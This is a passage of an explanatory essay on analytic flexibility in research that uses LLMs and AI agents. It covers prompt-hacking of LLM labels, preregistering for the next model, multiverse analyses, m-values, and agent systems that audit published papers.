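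The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result, so someone who wanted a false positive could nearly always get one. In 68.3% of cases with a real difference, some combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

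The 31% figure partly reflects a strict definition of error. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, that counts as a wrong conclusion. Error rates came close to 70% for p-values near 0.05. The models are also old now. But better prompts wouldn't have helped much, because prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for the type of task.

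Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10%. Adding LLM labels without a correction raised the rate to 30–40%. Statistical corrections that use the human labels to adjust for the model's errors brought false positives down to the intended level, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

Researchers can also fix the prompt in advance. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, recommend preregistering prompts and recording every later change, though they would prefer that researchers not use LLMs for most data analysis. Preregistration is a weaker safeguard here than in a human study, where the data don't exist yet when the researcher writes the plan. Anyone can generate data from a public model at any time, so a researcher can try 50 prompts today and preregister the best one tomorrow.

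*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop a prompt on current models, then preregister it with the full analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released afterwards, because the researchers could not have tuned the prompt on it.

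They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. In one task, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by humans, as human or AI-written. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. A combination counted as a hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to choose the later day at least 53% of the time.

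The next model blocked 17 of 23 hacks in the first task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the second (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol by preregistering the experiment in March 2026 and running it on the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, which blocked six of seven hacks. In a separate test with real effects added to the food data, switching to the next model detected the effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model.

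The food results are weaker evidence than they appear. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs of days would choose the later day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. The researchers calculated that a significant result would need 59%. Many of these "hacks" were therefore probably luck, which wouldn't carry over to the next model.

Their full results support this reading. In the food task, about 24% of all valid results crossed the 53% line, and the next model crossed it 27% of the time after a hack. A researcher who preregistered a hack would have done little better than one who picked a prompt at random. In the review task, about 12% of results crossed the line overall, but 26% did so after a hack, so some of those hacks carried over.

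The protocol has other limits. A researcher could secretly preregister many versions and publish the one that works, although registries have some defences against this. Naming only one company's models reduces the protection, to as little as 50% in these tests. A prompt that misleads every model will also mislead the next one. The wait for a new model is short, with a median of about ten days between August 2025 and May 2026. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would not work, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still had at least one hackable combination.

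Experiments with simulated participants have the same problem, since a user of S-Researcher can change a prompt and rerun the experiment until it gives the expected answer. The user could apply this protocol by designing the experiment on one model and running it once on the next. Nobody has shown that it works as well for simulated people as for labels. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that such experiments have problems closely matching the old ones in human research, including stopping when the result looks good and switching outcomes.

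### Whether strict plans prevent discovery

The usual objection to fixing the analysis in advance is that discoveries are often surprises. An agent that may only run planned tests will ignore unexpected patterns elsewhere in the data. Agents are also unusually good at searching for such patterns, so a strict plan gives up much of their value.

But a plan only has to restrict what the agents may claim. Suppose the school's plan is to compare average reading scores, and the agents find no clear difference. While exploring, one agent notices that the app seems to help pupils who started the year behind. The report should include both results, labelling the first as planned and the second as exploratory. If the school cares about the second result, it can write a new plan to test that result on next year's pupils.

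CONFIRM builds this separation into the software. A failed claim stays failed, but the LLM may propose revised analyses. A program rejects any proposal that changes the question, the expected direction, the datasets or the criteria for success. Each new attempt adds to the number of tests in the correction, and a revision that passes remains exploratory unless it also succeeds on holdout data not used in the search. Wei and colleagues report that this approach produced more supported revisions, with fewer LLM calls, than a standard method in which an LLM criticises and rewrites its own work.

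This answers the objection where new data are available, but it is less satisfying where they aren't. The surveys behind the immigration question cover a limited number of countries and years, and nobody can run the 1996 survey again. Agents have now searched those data thousands of times, and human researchers had published on them long before that. A new pattern in them may well be true, but it must remain exploratory until the next wave of the survey.

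The separation also makes fresh data the bottleneck. A pipeline can produce a hundred exploratory findings in an afternoon, but each one needs to be tested on fresh data before anyone relies on it. If the school can run only one new trial a year, it has to choose which finding to test, and the agents' exploratory p-values are a poor guide to that choice.

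## Reporting the full range of defensible analyses

If the school can run only one new trial, it needs to know how much each finding depends on the choices made in the analysis. An effect that appears in all 24 reasonable analyses of the existing data is a better candidate for the trial than one that appears in only one. Agents can run all 24 in minutes, so there is little excuse for reporting a single analysis.

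A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed it as an alternative to analyzing only one version of the data, which doesn't show readers what the other versions would have produced.

### A grid of 24 analyses

Suppose the school has run a larger trial of the reading app, and the analysis has three forks:

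- **Absent pupils:** keep them or exclude them (two options).
- **Outcome:** comprehension, reading speed or the average of the two (three options).
- **Adjustment:** none, age, last year's score or both (four options).

This gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 specifications. A specification curve shows them all in one figure. The upper part plots the 24 estimates as dots, from lowest to highest, each with a vertical line showing its confidence interval. The lower part has nine rows, one for each option. Below each dot, three marks show which options produced that estimate.

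The marks show which choices matter. If those for "keep" and "exclude" are spread evenly from left to right, the decision about absent pupils made little difference. If all the marks for reading speed are at the right-hand end, the choice of outcome largely determined the result. The school's results might look like this:

| Outcome | Estimated gain, in points | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
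| Comprehension | −0.6 to 0.9 | 0 of 8 |
| Reading speed | 2.2 to 3.6 | 7 of 8 |
| Average of the two | 0.9 to 2.1 | 1 of 8 |

An analyst who reported only the best result would say that the app improves reading by 3.6 points, but the full curve suggests that pupils may read faster without understanding more.

Eight of the 24 results are significant, but all 24 use the same pupils, so they tend to be significant together. The school can test the whole curve at once using shuffled data. If 39 of 499 shuffled datasets give at least eight significant results, the p-value is 40/500, or 0.08. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* describes such a test for a study of birth order. About 10% of the specifications were significant, and the researchers compared the curve with those from 500 shuffled datasets.

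Steegen et al. tried their method on a published study of whether fertility affects women's religiosity. The original researchers had reported that the effect differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to predict the next period, three ways to classify women who were dating, and two rules for excluding participants, one with three options and the other with two. Where possible, they took the options from earlier papers by the original research group. Of the 180 combinations, 60 were internally inconsistent, and only seven of the other 120 gave a significant result, compared with an average of six expected if there were no effect.

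### The m-value

A curve shows the range of results, but a reader may also want to know how unusual the reported one is. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, the paper with the persona experiment, introduces the m-value ("multiverse value") for this purpose. It is the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)},

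where t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. The formula takes the smaller tail and doubles it, like a two-sided p-value.

A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how the result would vary with new data if there were no effect. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how the result varies with the analysis. The paper combines them into four verdicts:

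| | Typical result (large m) | Extreme result (small m) |
|---|---|---|
| Small p | Robust signal | Analysis-fragile |
| Large p | No effect | Inconsistent |

These labels are slightly too strong. A large p-value can come from a study that is too small to detect a real effect. A result with a large m-value can still be wrong if most analysts share the same mistake, and one with a small m-value can be right if few analysts think of the best analysis.

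### Agentic Bootstrap

To calculate an m-value, someone has to know what the other analyses would have found. Human researchers rarely record the analyses they discard, but agents can log all of theirs. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* turns this into a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

1. An LLM reads the question and writes several personas, including two with opposing beliefs and one with no stated belief.
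2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every specification they try.
3. Other agents repair faulty statistical inference in the logged specifications and reject those with major errors.
4. The remaining results form the reference distribution.
5. The m-value is the share of this distribution that is at least as extreme as the reported result, doubled for a two-sided test.

Suppose 200 analyses of the app survive the third step. A company claims a gain of four points, and six of the analyses found a gain of at least that size. If the company had committed to testing only for a benefit, the m-value is 6/200, or 0.03. The two-sided m-value is twice that, or 0.06. It would be 0.03 if only three analyses had found a gain that large.

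The count is also uncertain. If the 200 analyses were independent, the true share could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%. They are not independent, because as few as two agents in this study could have logged all 200, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

For the immigration question, 60 runs costing about $100 produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 were kept. The estimates were negative in 71% of these, and the middle 95% of z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. The same data could therefore support either a strongly significant negative effect or a clearly significant positive one.

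The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams with pro- or anti-immigration views. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected if the analyses were typical draws from the reference distribution. Among significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had m-values below 0.05. One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, which means that about 1.5% of the agents' results were at least as negative.

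According to the paper, this pattern is consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it has other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent tried. The agents' analyses also went through a repair step, and the paper describes no such step for the human ones. An analysis that ignores clustering by country can also produce an enormous z-statistic without any selective reporting.

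The m-values were fairly robust to the choice of agent. When the researchers rebuilt the reference distribution with Codex, the rank correlation between the old and new m-values was 0.93.

### Ten published papers

Agentic Bootstrap uses whatever analyses the agents happen to try. Gao and Xiao concluded from their 150-agent pilot that this is wasteful, because most agents rediscover the same decision points. Their later system, agentic multiverse analysis, lists the decision points once and divides the work among specialised agents.

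First, an agent reproduces the paper's main estimate from the original data. Another agent lists the forks in the analysis, with 138–266 options per paper, without judging them. A validation agent then rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid before any alternative estimate exists. It checks whether the option measures what the paper claims to measure, whether it is statistically sound, and whether it duplicates another option. It also sets the method for calculating p-values.

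An implementation agent runs the chosen grid, usually 100–250 specifications, and a code reviewer checks the program against the approved list. Across ten papers, the reviewers found five errors serious enough to block the results and 41 other major errors. In one case, the implementation agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced believable numbers. The median cost per paper was $56, and the median agent time was 3.2 hours.

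Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal, which they keep anonymous. The system reproduced the original estimates for all ten, then produced 1,755 alternatives. The table shows how many of these had the same sign as the published effect, and how many also had a p-value below 0.05.

| Paper | Specifications | Same sign | Same sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
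| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

The effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. In Paper C, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the researchers had grouped their observations at a finer level, which is like giving the app to whole classes and then treating the pupils as unrelated. Grouping by area instead raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, although the typical estimate was still slightly larger than the published one.

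Paper E has a more basic problem. Its treatment reached places at different times, and the published effect came entirely from comparisons with places already treated. Without those comparisons, most estimates had the opposite sign.

The percentages can also make a paper look better than it is. Nearly half of Paper J's specifications (91) supported its conclusion, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened.

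A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a finding is false. If an effect is real but each specification has only a 50% chance of detecting it, half will miss it on average. Ten papers also don't show how common fragile findings are, especially since Gao and Xiao picked only five of them at random.

The system also compared each paper's text with its data. Five of the ten papers contained an assurance that the data did not support. One said that grouping at the level of assignment did not change the results, but every main result lost significance with that grouping. However, when researchers had identified and explained an important choice, the assessment often supported them.

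### Mapping what agents actually did

A list of forks written in advance can miss choices that analysts make without thinking about them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) starts from finished analyses instead. The system reads each program and its report, extracts every decision, and groups decisions that are the same but worded differently. It treats two options as separate decisions if one competent analyst could do both in a single script, and otherwise as alternatives at the same fork.

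The team applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the AI analyses of football referees from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and to 19 by human teams. It found 317 forks with 777 options in total, but most of the forks came up in few of the analyses. Only 17 forks were both common, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them, and contested, meaning that those analyses divided substantially between the options.

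In analyses not used to fit the model, these 17 forks explained about 26% of the variation in verdicts but only 3% of the variation in effect size. The most important fork for the verdict was how to calculate the standard errors. The researchers did not randomly assign analysts to these choices, so the figures show association rather than cause.

Written reports don't fully reveal these decisions. ForkSCOPE recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones from the reports alone. Its results also vary between runs. It found between 281 and 317 forks when it grouped identical input repeatedly, although every fork used by more than ten analyses in one complete build reappeared in another.

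Even a perfect map of the defensible analyses helps only if people use it well. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics. Each participant considered two questions, one about children and extramarital affairs and one about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. For one question they saw a single analysis, and for the other they saw three or nine on a specification curve. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

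The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result as

(final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

The score measures how far people move from their expectation towards the result they see, so someone who expects an effect of 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 scores 0.6. Seeing several analyses lowered this score by an average of 0.28. People also ended up closer to the median result, but they spent over two minutes longer and found the task harder. Showing nine analyses had little clear advantage over showing three.

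The single analysis was always the highest or lowest of the nine, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a typical one. Participants were told that the analyses were AI-generated, but human experts had designed them all. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 people suggested a specific alternative variable or model, so a user who sees one result is unlikely to think of the others unaided. Showing a curve doesn't always prevent confirmation bias, since one participant chose the analysis that best matched their beliefs.

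### Who decides what is defensible

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask what makes options truly arbitrary, rather than one better justified than the others. Adjusting for last year's score usually gives a more precise estimate than adjusting for nothing, yet the school's curve gives both the same weight. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. In those cases, there may be no better option.

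Gao and Xiao have a separate agent judge every option by fixed criteria, but different models apply the criteria differently. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated all ten assessments, it agreed with Claude Opus 5's original ratings on 221 of 334 matched options (66%) and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. The share of specifications that supported the published conclusion rose from 0% to 38% for Paper H and fell from 78% to 0% for Paper D's first outcome. In both cases, the models disagreed about how to calculate the p-values.

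Paper A shows how much such a decision can matter. It studies a policy that began on a single date, so the system tested the whole curve by pretending that the policy had begun on 172 other dates. At first, the p-value was 0.09. The code reviewer objected that some of the false dates were too close to the real one, and moving them further away lowered the p-value to 0.035. The objection was reasonable, but it meant that the result of a check on forking paths also depended on an analytic choice. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, later rejected this kind of test for Paper A.

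Gao and Xiao reply that an assessment should be open to challenge and that people must decide what its results mean. They want the original researchers to see the assessment and respond before anyone publishes it. This is sensible, but it means the system's percentage can only start a debate about the paper.

### Invalid and duplicate specifications

Bad specifications can make a good result look weak. Suppose an agent adds a fourth outcome to the school's grid, the number of library books borrowed, which the app is unlikely to affect in one term. None of the eight new specifications gives a significant result, so the share of significant results falls from 33% to 25%, although the reading scores have not changed. Conversely, if many analyses in a reference distribution wrongly ignore clustering, an inflated result will look typical and get a reassuring m-value.

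Both systems try to filter out such specifications. Gao and Xiao's validators rejected 281 of 1,857 options and rated another 624 questionable, some of which the system could still include with a warning. Agentic Bootstrap relies on the AI reviewer from the persona experiment, and that reviewer passed about half of the analyses that most human experts had failed. *ForkSCOPE* suggests judging each option instead of each complete analysis, so that one bad choice doesn't cause the rest of the analysis to be discarded.

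Near-duplicate specifications are harder to deal with. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their percentages count every specification once, however similar it is to the others. An agent that lists four nearly identical ways to exclude outliers gives that approach four times the weight.

### Forks that agents miss and lists that favour a result

A specification that no agent proposes can't appear on the curve. None of the 150 agents in the pilot used an approach that most human teams had used. For Paper I, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed adjusting for a trend that existed before the treatment. In its analysis, 46% of specifications supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the original assessment. Gao and Xiao report that every missing fork they noticed made a paper look more robust, and they recommend combining lists from several models.

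Lists of choices drawn from finished work can also help. Balaji and colleagues found that 60% of the most common decisions in their map had no counterpart in the list Bertran and colleagues had prepared. But no list can include choices made before the data existed, such as how the school wrote its reading test.

Whoever writes the list of specifications can also tailor it to get a particular result. If the school leaves comprehension out of its grid, 8 of the remaining 16 specifications are significant, but if it leaves out reading speed instead, only one is. The school could report either version as a full multiverse analysis.

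*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can selectively add or omit analyses, and proposes that a group of people build the list of analyses together. Gao and Xiao require the agents to finish and rate their list before they see any estimates. Balaji and colleagues' ForkSCOPE hides which options would raise or lower the result, so users have to choose the ones they find defensible, but they haven't yet tested whether this works with real users.

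These safeguards do little against a researcher who repeats the whole assessment with several models and submits only the most favourable report. For Paper H, that would mean choosing 38% over 0%. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* recommends fixing and reporting the agents, personas and prompts, and having reviewers run the procedure themselves. A journal could go further by choosing the models before it receives the paper and publishing every assessment it runs.
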